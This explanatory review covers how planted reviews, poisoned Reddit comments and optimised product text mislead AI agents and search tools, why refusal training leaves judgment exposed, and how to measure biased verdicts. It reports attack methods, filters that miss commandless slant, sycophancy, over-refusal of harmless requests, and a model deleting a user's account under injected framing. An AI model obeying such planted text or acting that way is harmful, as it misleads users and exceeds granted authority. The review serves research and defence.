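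In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted texts on copies of six popular websites to make agents click a button or link that led to a malicious site. Each text combined a persuasion technique with a known method of manipulating language models. The agents clicked in 25% of runs on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Because every text pushed the agent to leave its task, TRAP measures prompt injection. Its results are sometimes cited as evidence about persuasion, but they can't show how persuasion alone would affect an agent's verdict.

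### Thirteen words on a popular page

An attacker can reach agents by commenting on a popular page that already appears in search results, without having to get a new page to rank there. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) first checked how often agents return to the same pages. They gave three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and how to cancel an internet contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit. On nearly every topic, at least one such page turned up for several differently worded questions, so an attacker doesn't need to guess the exact question.

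The team then added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the one user-written page each agent retrieved most often on a topic. They edited the search results before the agent received them, so nothing false appeared on the real web.

| Agent | Retrieved the edited page | Cited it | Named the invented product | Named it, when the agent retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
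| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the added text. According to its detailed results, those figures are the share of reports that name the product, counting only runs in which the agent retrieved the edited page. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product.

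The 13 added words were also a large share of what the agents read, because Reddit blocks simple automated readers and the agents otherwise saw only a search preview of about 25 words. A real comment near the bottom of a long discussion might never appear in that preview. To test a case less favourable to the manipulation, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents whole discussions, with about 130 promotional words at the end of up to three pages per topic. The agents still named the product in 18% to 31% of all reports.

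Getting an agent to mention a product is a much weaker result than getting it to choose that product. In one example, the report recommended a fictitious Mexican restaurant in Austin, but listed it after several real ones. In the Peking University experiment, the agent cited the praise in nearly every run, but the praise almost never changed its top pick. A mention can still do harm when the product is dangerous. In a further test with 460 questions about medical supplements, a similar edit led the agent to recommend a nonexistent compound in 10% of reports.

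Some topics were harder to attack than others. The agents readily recommended an invented roadside assistance company but were less likely to recommend an invented cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, they never retrieved the edited page, because their searches rarely returned the same user-written page twice.

Zhang and colleagues counted commercial agents' citations but did not attack the agents. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research. This suggests that Gemini is more exposed, though an agent can also be influenced by a page it reads but doesn't cite.

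### Writing product pages for AI search

Companies have long adjusted their websites to rank higher in search engines. Doing the same for AI-written answers is called generative engine optimisation. It ranges from adding clear descriptions and useful statistics, to rewording text in the way FramingBench tested, to posting fake reviews. A seller can measure success by how often the AI cites or recommends its page.

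In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to move a product from the bottom of a list to the top. They collected real Amazon search results in 15 product categories and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, ten products at a time. An automated procedure added text to the last product's listing, checked how the model ranked it, and revised the text until the ranking was close to the desired one. The most successful texts imitated a shopper's reasoning or a customer's review. With the best type of text, the last product came first in 80.3% of cases on average.

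Differences between the two tests may explain why this attack worked when praise failed in the Peking University experiment. The Amazon attacker could try many texts on the target model and knew the competing products. The models also had little information beyond the listings, and without the added text they largely kept Amazon's original order, so the attacker had little independent judgment to overcome. The agents in the Peking University experiment could read independent reviews that clearly favoured another product. The 80.3% figure is therefore more relevant to a shopping assistant that ranks sellers' own descriptions than to an agent that looks for outside evidence. It also comes from a simulation with models from 2024 and 2025, not a live shopping service.

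### Does persuasion carry over into later work?

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion in a conversation on one topic affects an agent's later work on another. They had an agent state its view on a controversial question, such as whether governments should regulate online privacy, and then showed it an argument for the opposite view. Afterwards, the agent researched an unrelated subject on the web. In a comparison group, the earlier conversation was equally long but neutral.

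After the persuasive conversation, the agent spent 56% longer on its research and visited 16.3% more websites than after the neutral one. That sounds like a strong effect, but a third group with no earlier conversation makes it look different:

| Earlier conversation | Average research time | Websites visited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 seconds | 2.5 |
| Neutral | 61 seconds | 2.1 |
| Persuasive | 96 seconds | 2.4 |

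The persuaded agent behaved much like one that had no conversation, so the neutral conversation may have made the agent less thorough. The results were also similar whether or not the agent had changed its mind. Persuasion on one topic may alter later work, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The main tests used GPT-4.1 nano, a small older model. The experiment measured how much the agent searched, not whether its conclusions were worse.

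### What has happened on deployed systems

Zendel and colleagues tested their planted reviews on four commercial browser assistants, which read whatever page the user has open. They put a page about fictitious tour operators online and asked each assistant for a recommendation 20 times per attack. When the planted reviews described a hazard, Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant chose the attacker's firm every time, Perplexity's Comet did so in 60% of trials and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. Injected commands worked every time on Brave, in 20% of trials on Edge, and never on Comet or Codex. Because the page was staged, the test shows how the assistants judge such a page but not how often a customer would come across one.

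*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) tested whether planted posts reach the answers of real AI search services. The researchers invented ten harmless topics and published a post about each on YouTube and on the Chinese sites Sohu and CSDN. They then asked ten services three questions per topic every day for a week. One invented concept appeared in about 35% of the 210 answers on that topic, across six services. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the widest range of topics, while DeepSeek cited none. Southern's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (2026), which apparently describes the same study, reports that four tools for the English-language web cited the concept within a week but that most other topics didn't reach the answers.

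This shows that an ordinary post can reach commercial AI search within days. But a topic that nobody else has written about is the easiest case, because no other evidence outweighs the post. A supplier trying to displace well-known competitors has a much harder task. The researchers also counted a topic as a success if a single answer cited a post or repeated one of its distinctive details.

Companies are already trying to influence commercial AI systems. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, published by 404 Media, that sellers of peptides, which some people take as supplements, were spamming a Reddit forum for this purpose. According to Zhang and colleagues, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements have confirmed such attempts, and at least one forum has changed its moderation rules in response.

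Reddit is an attractive target because AI systems rely on it heavily. Company executives and outside studies rank it among the sources chatbots cite most often (Bloomberg, *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI*, 2026). Reddit now uses language models to look for marketers who plant fake conversations that could later appear as recommendations in ChatGPT or Gemini (Vivek, *Reddit’s AI is hunting brands that dress marketing slop up as honest*, 2026). These reports are good evidence that companies attempt this kind of manipulation, but they don't show how often it changes a recommendation or what a customer buys.

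## Why does training a model to refuse leave its judgment exposed?

A language model that has only learned to predict text will often help with a harmful request. To change this, its developer pairs harmful and harmless requests with suitable responses and trains the model further on these pairs. In the simplest method, the model learns to imitate the responses. A second method adds written reasons for each decision. In preference training, the model gets a good and a bad response to the same request and learns to make the good one more likely.

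Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared these methods on three small open models. They then tried 2,000 jailbreaks on each trained model, along with 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Each cell gives the share of jailbreaks that worked, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model refused:

| Safety training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
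|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% / 6% | 59% / 0% | 51% / 17% |
| Imitation | 48% / 60% | 44% / 36% | 35% / 62% |
| Imitation with reasons | 45% / 43% | 39% / 1% | 37% / 24% |
| Preference training | 22% / 34% | 3% / 32% | 19% / 32% |

Every method made jailbreaks less successful, but most of the trained models also refused many more harmless requests. The boundary they had learned between requests to answer and requests to decline was often in the wrong place.

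OpenAI used a more elaborate procedure for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how it works:

1. OpenAI writes a policy for each category of risk, such as privacy or illegal activity.
2. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant policy and consults the policy before it answers.
3. A second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI removes the policy from the remaining prompts and trains the new model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer without it.
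4. In a final stage of trial and error, the model earns a reward for correctly choosing whether to refuse.

Whether a trained model refuses still depends heavily on how a request sounds. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 in two ways for the same information about igniting fireworks material. It fully answered the version that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

### What refusal looks like inside a model

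Researchers can partly locate this boundary in the model's internal activity. They record the activity, a long list of numbers, while the model reads harmful and harmless requests, and then subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) cites earlier work which found that removing this direction suppresses refusal, while adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. Other researchers think several related directions are involved. Nguyen and colleagues also review evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

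Zong and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for refusals. They took two pairs of models, each with one safety-trained model and a matching one without that training, and copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other. They tested the hybrids on three sets of 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In one pair, copying the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals. Copying the attention layers, which move information between tokens, produced only 5, 2 and 10. The feed-forward hybrid also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts. In both pairs, layers 8 to 11 were the most useful block of feed-forward layers.

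The samples are small, and in the other pair the feed-forward layers restored only 4 of 30 refusals on one of the sets. But the experiments suggest that refusal depends on a fairly specific part of the model. That part separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a purchasing manager's question about a supplier is harmless whether the supplier's file is complete or slanted. Strengthening the refusal direction might stop the model from assessing the supplier at all, but there is no obvious reason it would help the model notice a missing accident figure.

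### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5. Under the new method, which it calls safe completions, the model can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest an alternative. In the trial-and-error stage, one grader scores the answer's safety *s* from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1. The reward is:

reward = *h* × *s*

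Safe-completion training gives no reward for a dangerous answer, however helpful, and little for an unexplained refusal. To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from ChatGPT conversations. The safe-completion version was safer than the other on requests that could serve a good or bad purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones.

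Grading the answer doesn't necessarily protect judgment, because "safe" here means that the answer complies with the content policy. "Low risk" and "I can't tell without figures for the third plant" both comply, so *s* is 1 for each and the reward depends entirely on *h*. If a grader gives the confident verdict 0.9 for helpfulness and the cautious one 0.6, training will favour the confident one. A careful grader could reverse those scores, but it would have to notice that the third plant's figures are missing from the same slanted file. This reward also applies only to safety-related prompts, and a question about a supplier of machine parts would probably not count as one.

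### Five reasons a slanted file gets through

- The request is legitimate. Buyers are supposed to ask about safety, so nothing in the question should trigger a refusal.
- Answering is the right behaviour. A model that declined to assess any supplier that writes its own file would be of little use to a buyer.
- The error shows only when someone compares two versions of the context, because "low risk" is the correct verdict for many suppliers.
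- The filters that developers place around a model mostly search for commands, falsehoods or harmful topics. The supplier's file contains none of these.
- Training on human approval can reward agreement. If the manager mentions that the supplier seems fine, the model may have learned that people like answers that confirm what they already think.

### A label on one input, a constraint on two

The third reason can be stated formally. Refusal training uses requests *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, each with a label *y* that is either "comply" or "decline". If *f*(*x*) is what the model does with a request, training tries to reduce:

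total error = error(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + error(*f*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + …

Each term involves a single input. Sound judgment requires a relation between two. Let *L*(*c*) be the log-odds that the model gives to a claim after reading context *c*, and let *m* be some added material. By Bayes' rule:

*L*(*c* + *m*) − *L*(*c*) = ln(likelihood ratio of *m*, given *c*)

Suppose a model puts the chance that a supplier is safe at 50% without seeing the 9 out of 10 the supplier gave itself, and at 80% after seeing it. Its log-odds rise from 0 to 1.39. If every supplier gives itself a 9, the score is no evidence of safety (its likelihood ratio is 1), so the log-odds should have stayed at 0. But 80% looks reasonable on its own, so a trainer who sees only the second response has nothing to correct. If the supplier only rewords the file, the log-odds should be the same for both versions.

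A model can therefore match every refusal label and still violate this constraint. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, make a similar argument about AI agents that use more authority than the user granted. They note that the usual safety score depends only on whether the model refused and whether the request was malicious. Two responses that match on both get the same score, even if one deletes a folder and the other an entire account. Likewise, "low risk" and "high risk" are both non-refusals of a harmless request, so they get the same refusal score.

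Li and Zhao argue that no amount of training can teach a model to stay within the authority a user granted it, because the text it reads doesn't state what that authority is. The analogy to the supplier's file is limited because the file does mention three plants, so training could at least teach a model to look for the third one's figures.

Resistance to jailbreaks also involves pairs of inputs. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as "a failure of invariance", since the harmful purpose stays the same while the wording around it changes. But the correct response to a disguised harmful request is still to decline, so a trainer can label that request without looking at the undisguised version. With a supplier's file, the correct response depends on how much weight the added material deserves, and sometimes the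 verdict should change a lot.

A trainer can also label judgments one at a time when the right answers are known, as in a medical exam, and this could teach a model to resist some misleading context. But that is training for accuracy, and it relies on labels that identify the correct verdict, which a "comply" label doesn't do.

### Filters look for the wrong signs

Developers don't rely on refusal training alone. Luo and colleagues describe several defences against prompt injection that mark outside text as data or train a model to follow instructions only from approved sources. Other defences scan each page for planted commands. All of these defences are designed for attacks that contain an instruction.

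Luo and colleagues tested one such scanner in their experiment with invented products. A language model checked every page the research agent retrieved and discarded any that tried to command an AI. It caught all the pages with planted commands and rejected no ordinary ones. When pages contained a command, the scanner reduced the share of runs in which the agent picked the attacker's product from 3.1% to zero. But it flagged none of the pages that promoted an invented buying criterion. With those pages, the agent picked the attacker's product in 20.0% of runs with or without the scanner, and the scanner increased the text the models processed by about 69%.

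Another defense discarded follow-up searches that strayed too far from the user's question. It removed 39% of the searches for the invented criterion and 9% of searches in runs without an attack, but the attacker's success rate stayed at 20.0%. Searches for the criterion looked much like ordinary research, and the agent had often already found the attacker's pages in its first round of searches.

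Slanted but accurate passages cause the same problem for other filters. Wu and Saxena describe defences that look for planted instructions, false claims, or unusual patterns in a model's attention, which can reveal hidden trigger phrases. They designed their passages to show none of these signs, and checking each sentence did not distinguish them from other passages.

Standard defences also did little against the rewritten product comparisons in *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*. The rewriting left the specifications unchanged, so a filter that checked only those would have flagged nothing.

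A filter can catch material without commands if its designers know which signs to look for. *SCI-Defense* (2026) presents a filter designed to recognise persuasive argument in product listings. It caught most listings that argued for their own product and wrongly flagged only about 1% of honest ones, but it missed listings that simply exaggerated. The supplier's omission leaves no sign of persuasion for such a filter to detect.

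Training a model to reject attacks can have the same weakness as an external filter. Li and Zhao cite a model trained to resist prompt injection. When retrieved text presented deleting a user's account as a routine test, the model deleted the account in 78% of such attacks, while the original model refused. The request lacked the wording that the model had learned to associate with attacks.

### Rewards for agreement

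Refusal training is usually only part of a model's later training. Developers also reward the answers people prefer, which aren't always the most accurate. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that both human raters and the models trained to predict their ratings can rate convincing agreement above a correct answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that sycophancy increases with a model's size and with training to follow instructions.

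This gives a developer two goals that barely interact. A refusal label can outweigh the reward for pleasing the user on a harmful request, but a question about a supplier has no such label to offset any reward for agreement. A rater could still counter that reward by checking the file and rating accurately, but checking takes longer than judging whether an answer sounds helpful. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) also mentions evidence that models trained on human feedback can become better at hiding their errors from the people who rate them.

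### Does resistance to jailbreaks carry over to judgment?

In both jailbreaks and sycophancy, extra text changes an answer that it shouldn't. Irpan and colleagues trained models to ignore such text. They had a model answer a plain prompt, then trained it to give the same answer when the prompt included a user's mistaken opinion or a jailbreak. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this "consistency training" cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%.

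The closest thing to a direct test of transfer comes from Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained copies of Gemma 3 27B on one problem each and then tested every copy on the others:

| What the training covered | Sycophancy (untrained model = 1) | Jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.00 | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% |
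| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% |
| Staying calm when a user keeps rejecting answers | 0.94 | 87% |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, but jailbreaks worked as often as before. The drop in sycophancy therefore probably didn't come from a stronger tendency to refuse. The model may instead have learned to pay less attention to the text surrounding a question. Training against sycophancy hardly affected ordinary jailbreaks, although attacks that write the first words of the model's reply for it succeeded less often.

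The last row shows that transfer can also be harmful. A model that had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure was much more likely to help with dangerous requests.

These results come from one model, and the sycophancy copy was trained with a different variant of the method from the other two, so the rows are not cleanly comparable. Training on jailbreaks also did nothing to stop them, which is odd given how well the same method worked for Irpan and colleagues. The sycophancy tests measured whether a model gives in to a suggested answer, so they provide little evidence of how it would handle a file with a missing accident figure, where there is no extra text to ignore.

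#### Less sycophancy, but not much more refusal

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model that is less eager to please also refuses more harmful requests. They trained three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic answers, which would normally make the models sycophantic. In some runs, they switched on an internal feature associated with sycophancy during training, so that the weights needed to change less to fit the answers, and switched it off afterwards.

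In the largest model, this left 62% less sycophancy than ordinary training on the same answers. Refusal of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1%, and in the smallest model it fell. Switching on randomly chosen features sometimes improved refusal just as much, so even the small gain may be unrelated to sycophancy. The experiment was, if anything, slightly biased towards finding a link between sycophancy and refusal, because one of the seven kinds of conversation used to identify the feature involved harmful requests.

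The results were different when the researchers added a line pressuring the model to comply. Under this pressure, ordinary training on sycophantic answers had substantially weakened refusal, and the intervention recovered about 95% of the loss in the largest model. Sycophancy therefore seems to matter for refusal mainly when the user pressures the model. This fits the Wharton experiment, in which ordinary persuasion increased compliance with forbidden requests. These results don't show that a model trained to refuse under pressure will also stick to a sound verdict on a supplier.

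#### Would training on reasons help?

A more promising idea is to teach a model why it should refuse, in the hope that it learns to think about the situation instead of reacting to certain words. The results of Nguyen and colleagues offer some support. Compared with plain imitation, adding reasons reduced wrongful refusals in all three models and nearly eliminated them in Gemma. It also produced a recognisably different pattern of internal activity in each model.

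Teaching a model why some requests are harmful can help it tell them apart from harmless ones more accurately. But it doesn't teach the model that a seller may have reported only the best three of its ten tests. Training it on reasons about evidence might, but that would be a different kind of training.

#### The missing experiment

Some studies have tested the same systems for both obedience to planted commands and errors of judgment. In experiments by Luo and colleagues and by Zendel and colleagues, several systems that rarely or never obeyed such commands were still misled by an invented buying criterion or safety warning. Resisting commands therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment, although this evidence is about prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

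*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* comes closer by testing persuasion on both general-knowledge and safety questions. But comparing two scores for finished models can't establish what refusal training does, because those models also differ in size, knowledge and much else. A proper test would be to train copies of one model with different amounts or kinds of refusal training, then measure both their resistance to jailbreaks and how far slanted context shifts their verdicts. No published study appears to have done this. Nguyen and colleagues have released models that differ mainly in their method of refusal training, which would be a good starting point.

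### Declining to answer from flawed material

A model can also refuse a harmless request because its evidence is inadequate, and this kind of refusal directly involves judgment. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models on this ability, which they call selective refusal.

They began with questions that leading models could answer correctly from the supplied documents, then had language models introduce six kinds of defects. The altered material might be ambiguous, contradict itself, lack a necessary fact, conflict with an assumption in the question, lack the right level of detail, or offer only facts when the question asked for an opinion or prediction. In one example of insufficient detail, the question asks for a city's average income, but the documents give only two people's salaries. The purchasing manager has a similar problem, with figures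 for two plants and a question about the whole firm.

Each defect came in three levels of severity. At the lowest level, a competent model should still answer, and at the other two it should decline and give the correct reason. This design penalises models that decline whenever they see a slight problem. Even the leading models gave the correct reason less than half the time when they had several documents to read. Some refused more than 60% of the questions they should have answered, while others answered confidently despite serious defects. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning produced better results.

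The score below 50% probably overstates how often models were fooled. A model that declined but called a contradiction "missing information" was marked wrong, even though its refusal would still have protected the user. But the prompt also gave the models refusal codes, which reminded them that they could decline. A manager who just asks for an assessment gives no such reminder. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

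Muhamed and colleagues found that models can learn selective refusal through training, so developers could teach it alongside the refusal of harmful requests. It would help most when selective evidence leaves a visible gap, as in the supplier's file. It would help less against anchoring or framing, where the model may have all the facts and should answer while ignoring the slant. Declining to answer also has a drawback if a delay benefits the supplier.

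## How can sound judgment under misleading context be measured?

A misled model's verdict can look reasonable, so a tester must know the right answer beforehand and then check whether added material moves the model away from it.

### Building a test

A test based on supplier files could have five steps:

1. The tester picks a case with a known answer, such as the file of a supplier that a regulator found to be unsafe. The file must contain enough evidence for a careful reader to reach the same conclusion.
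2. The model judges the original file. This is the clean run, and the tester repeats it because a model can answer the same prompt differently.
3. The tester adds one piece of misleading material, such as the supplier's own rating of 9 out of 10, and runs the model again with everything else unchanged.
4. People who haven't seen the model's answers check that the right answer is still right. Some of the altered questions in the medical test by Zhou and colleagues failed this check.
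5. The tester builds a matched case with added evidence that *should* change the answer, such as a regulator's audit showing that the accident figures belonged to another firm. This evidence should be about as long as the misleading material and appear in the same place.

Without the fifth step, a model that ignored all added material would get a perfect score, even though it would still answer "high risk" after the audit had cleared the supplier. The matched case reveals this failure, provided the tester gives credit only when the model gets both versions right.

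Joint scoring can make a large difference. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether models can predict when a sensory cue will change a story character's belief. In 138 matched groups of stories, only the cue varied. Models got both the sufficient-cue and insufficient-cue versions right 47.4% of the time when the insufficient cue was irrelevant, but only 26.7% when it was relevant. The same design can be used to test how models judge evidence, although that task is slightly different from predicting a character's beliefs.

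A tester can also take evidence away. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) reports that models tend to change an answer when someone withdraws some of the evidence for it, even if the remaining evidence still justifies the answer. A test that only adds material would miss this error.

### Counting changed answers

The simplest measure is the flip rate. For initially correct answers, it is:

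flip rate = cases right at first and wrong afterwards / cases right at first

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies the same formula to AI judges and calls it the bias sensitivity rate. A second version counts only the switches that the added material was meant to cause:

targeted flip rate = cases right at first that switch to the promoted answer / cases right at first

In the medical test, the targeted flip rate was about 6 points below the flip rate because some answers switched to a wrong option other than the targeted one.

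A model's answer can flip between runs by chance, even if the tester adds nothing to the prompt. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each case correctly, independently on every run, then 20% of the answers that were right the first time will be wrong the second time. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, found that neutral changes to the prompt produced flip rates similar to those Liu and Gao were trying to explain, so they dropped the explanation. A tester should therefore repeat the run without the misleading context and report how often the answer changes.

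It also helps to count changes in both directions. In one of Liu and Gao's comparisons, false notes turned 10 correct verdicts wrong and 1 wrong verdict correct. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.2% of the time, according to McNemar's exact test.

Flip rates ignore movement that doesn't cross the line between two answers. The shift in log-odds includes it. If the model gives a claim probability *p*₀ before the added material and *p*₁ after it:

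shift = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

The excess shift is the observed change in the AI's log-odds minus the logarithm of the material's likelihood ratio, which is the shift that Bayes' rule allows. A self-rating that provides no evidence should cause no shift, so any shift it causes is excess.

Models can also respond too little to context. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares the same models when told that a category makes up 20% of a set of texts and when told that it makes up 80%. The odds go from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so the models' log-odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, moved by only 0.18 to 1.40. On a test with only misleading cues, this weak response would have looked like a strength.

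### Stated confidence

A tester can also ask for the probability that the answer is right. The Brier score is the mean squared error of these probabilities:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability for case *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower values are better.

Calibration error measures only the match between confidence and accuracy. In the version in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), the tester sorts the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

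calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |share correct in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in the bin. Both measures are worth taking before and after the context changes, because they can disagree. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, always with the same confidence:

| Condition | Right answers | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
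| Clean | 80 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Misleading context, confidence unchanged | 50 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Misleading context, confidence falls too | 50 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the model has lost 30 correct answers but is still perfectly calibrated, though the Brier score does reflect the loss. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that this score is lowest only when the stated probabilities match how often the model is right.

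Attacks can affect calibration in real models too. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the calibration error of GPT-4, now an old model, rose in most cases after adversarial changes to the text.

Scoring must also account for refusals, since misleading context may make a model decline to answer. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) treats a refusal on a four-option question as a random answer with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that most often refuse difficult questions.

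Measuring a model's stated confidence is no substitute for measuring its verdict. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models failed to abstain when the penalty for a wrong answer rose, although their stated confidence stayed about as informative as before. A model could likewise report doubts about a supplier and still recommend it.

### Threshold and discrimination

Misleading context can harm a reviewer's judgment in two ways. It can reduce discrimination, the reviewer's ability to tell flawed files from sound ones. It can also change the threshold, which is how much evidence of a flaw the reviewer needs before flagging a file.

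Suppose a reviewer reads 100 flawed files and 100 sound ones, first with neutral instructions and then with a reassuring remark added to every file:

| Condition | Flawed files flagged | Sound files flagged | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90 | 30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Reassured | 70 | 10 | 80% | 1.81 | +0.38 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

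*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

*H* is the share of flawed files that the reviewer flags, and *F* is the share of sound files it flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.282 and 30% becomes −0.524. For the neutral reviewer, *d′* is 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.806. The reassured reviewer has the same *d′*, so it distinguishes flawed files from sound ones equally well. Its higher *c* means it needs more evidence before flagging a file.

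Accuracy and *d′* are unchanged, but missed flaws have risen from 10 to 30 and false alarms have fallen from 30 to 10. If a missed flaw is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm, measured in false alarms, rises from 130 to 310.

Accuracy can even improve when a reviewer misses more flaws. If only 10% of files were flawed, the same two reviewers would be right 72% and 88% of the time, and the one scoring 88% would miss three times as many flaws as the other. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of building damage, describes the opposite case, in which a benchmark contains many badly damaged buildings and a model can raise its accuracy by flagging more readily, without discriminating any better.

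A constant *d′* is even less comforting if only some files carry the reassurance. In the example, every file did. If only suppliers with something to hide add it, the reviewer flags 70 flawed files and 30 sound ones, accuracy falls to 70%, and *d′* falls to 1.05. The reassurance seemed only to shift the reviewer's threshold when every file carried it, but used selectively it helps bad suppliers pass.

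*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines models as overseers, notes that a judge's accuracy can change because it detects errors better or because it has become more suspicious, and that these causes have opposite implications for design. A new threshold can correct a change in how readily the judge flags outputs, but it can't restore a lost ability to tell which ones contain errors.

The formula for *d′* assumes that the evidence varies equally among flawed and sound files. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a fuller method for cases where it doesn't. The tester collects confidence ratings, treats each level of confidence as a possible threshold, and plots *H* against *F* at each one. The area under the curve is the chance that the model rates a random flawed file as more suspicious than a random sound one.

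### What two studies of code reviewers found

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight models on security reviews. They kept the code the same and changed the stated author, the description of the task or the reported result of an earlier check. Each change had a reassuring and an alarming version, in two wordings, and they also used a neutral prompt. The main set contained 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and the repaired version of each.

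Shahriar and colleagues found that the context changed detection and false alarms by almost the same amount. Llama 3.3 flagged vulnerable files 41 percentage points more often, and repaired files 45 points more often, when told that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when told it had marked the code safe. Across 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, each one-point increase in detection came with a 0.994-point increase in false alarms.

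This is good evidence that the models became more or less willing to flag code. It is weaker evidence that context leaves discrimination intact, because the models could barely tell vulnerable files from sound ones to begin with. Only 49% to 55% of the files they flagged were vulnerable, and flagging at random would give 50%. A model that can't tell the two groups apart will always flag them at nearly the same rate, so the two rates have to move together. A better reviewer's rates can change by different amounts. If the neutral reviewer in the 200-file example became more suspicious and flagged 97 flawed files, it would flag about 53 sound ones at the same *d′*, adding 7 detections and 23 false alarms.

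GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable files only when a senior security engineer was named as the author. It described the actual flaw in two of them, was partly right about two and was clearly wrong about five. A test that records only the verdict would count all nine as successes.

Shahriar and colleagues accept that some of the context could be useful, since a junior author might justify a closer look. They argue that a closer look wouldn't raise false alarms, so the models must have been taking a shortcut. But if junior developers do write more vulnerable code, a reviewer who can't perfectly tell vulnerable code from safe code should flag more of their files, and some of the extra flags will be false alarms. A justified change in the prior therefore looks the same as a biased change in threshold. To separate them, a tester has to know how informative the cue is and compare the change in flagging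 with what Bayes' rule allows.

Liu and Gao avoid part of this problem by using claims that the model can check. Their program listed the risky operations in a piece of code and the safety checks that protected them. They then falsified some of its notes. A false assurance said that a missing check was present in vulnerable code, and a false alarm said that an existing check was missing from repaired code. The comparison was always with true notes about the same operations:

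assurance shift = P("safe" with a false assurance) − P("safe" with true notes)

alarm shift = P("vulnerable" with a false alarm) − P("vulnerable" with true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If false notes only changed a model's willingness to flag code, the two shifts would be about equal and the asymmetry about zero. Instead, false assurances lowered one DeepSeek model's detection of vulnerable code from 75% to 64%, while false alarms raised the share of repaired code it cleared from 67% to 79%. Liu and Gao then registered a prediction and tested it on seven new models. The asymmetry averaged 0.16 and was positive in six of them.

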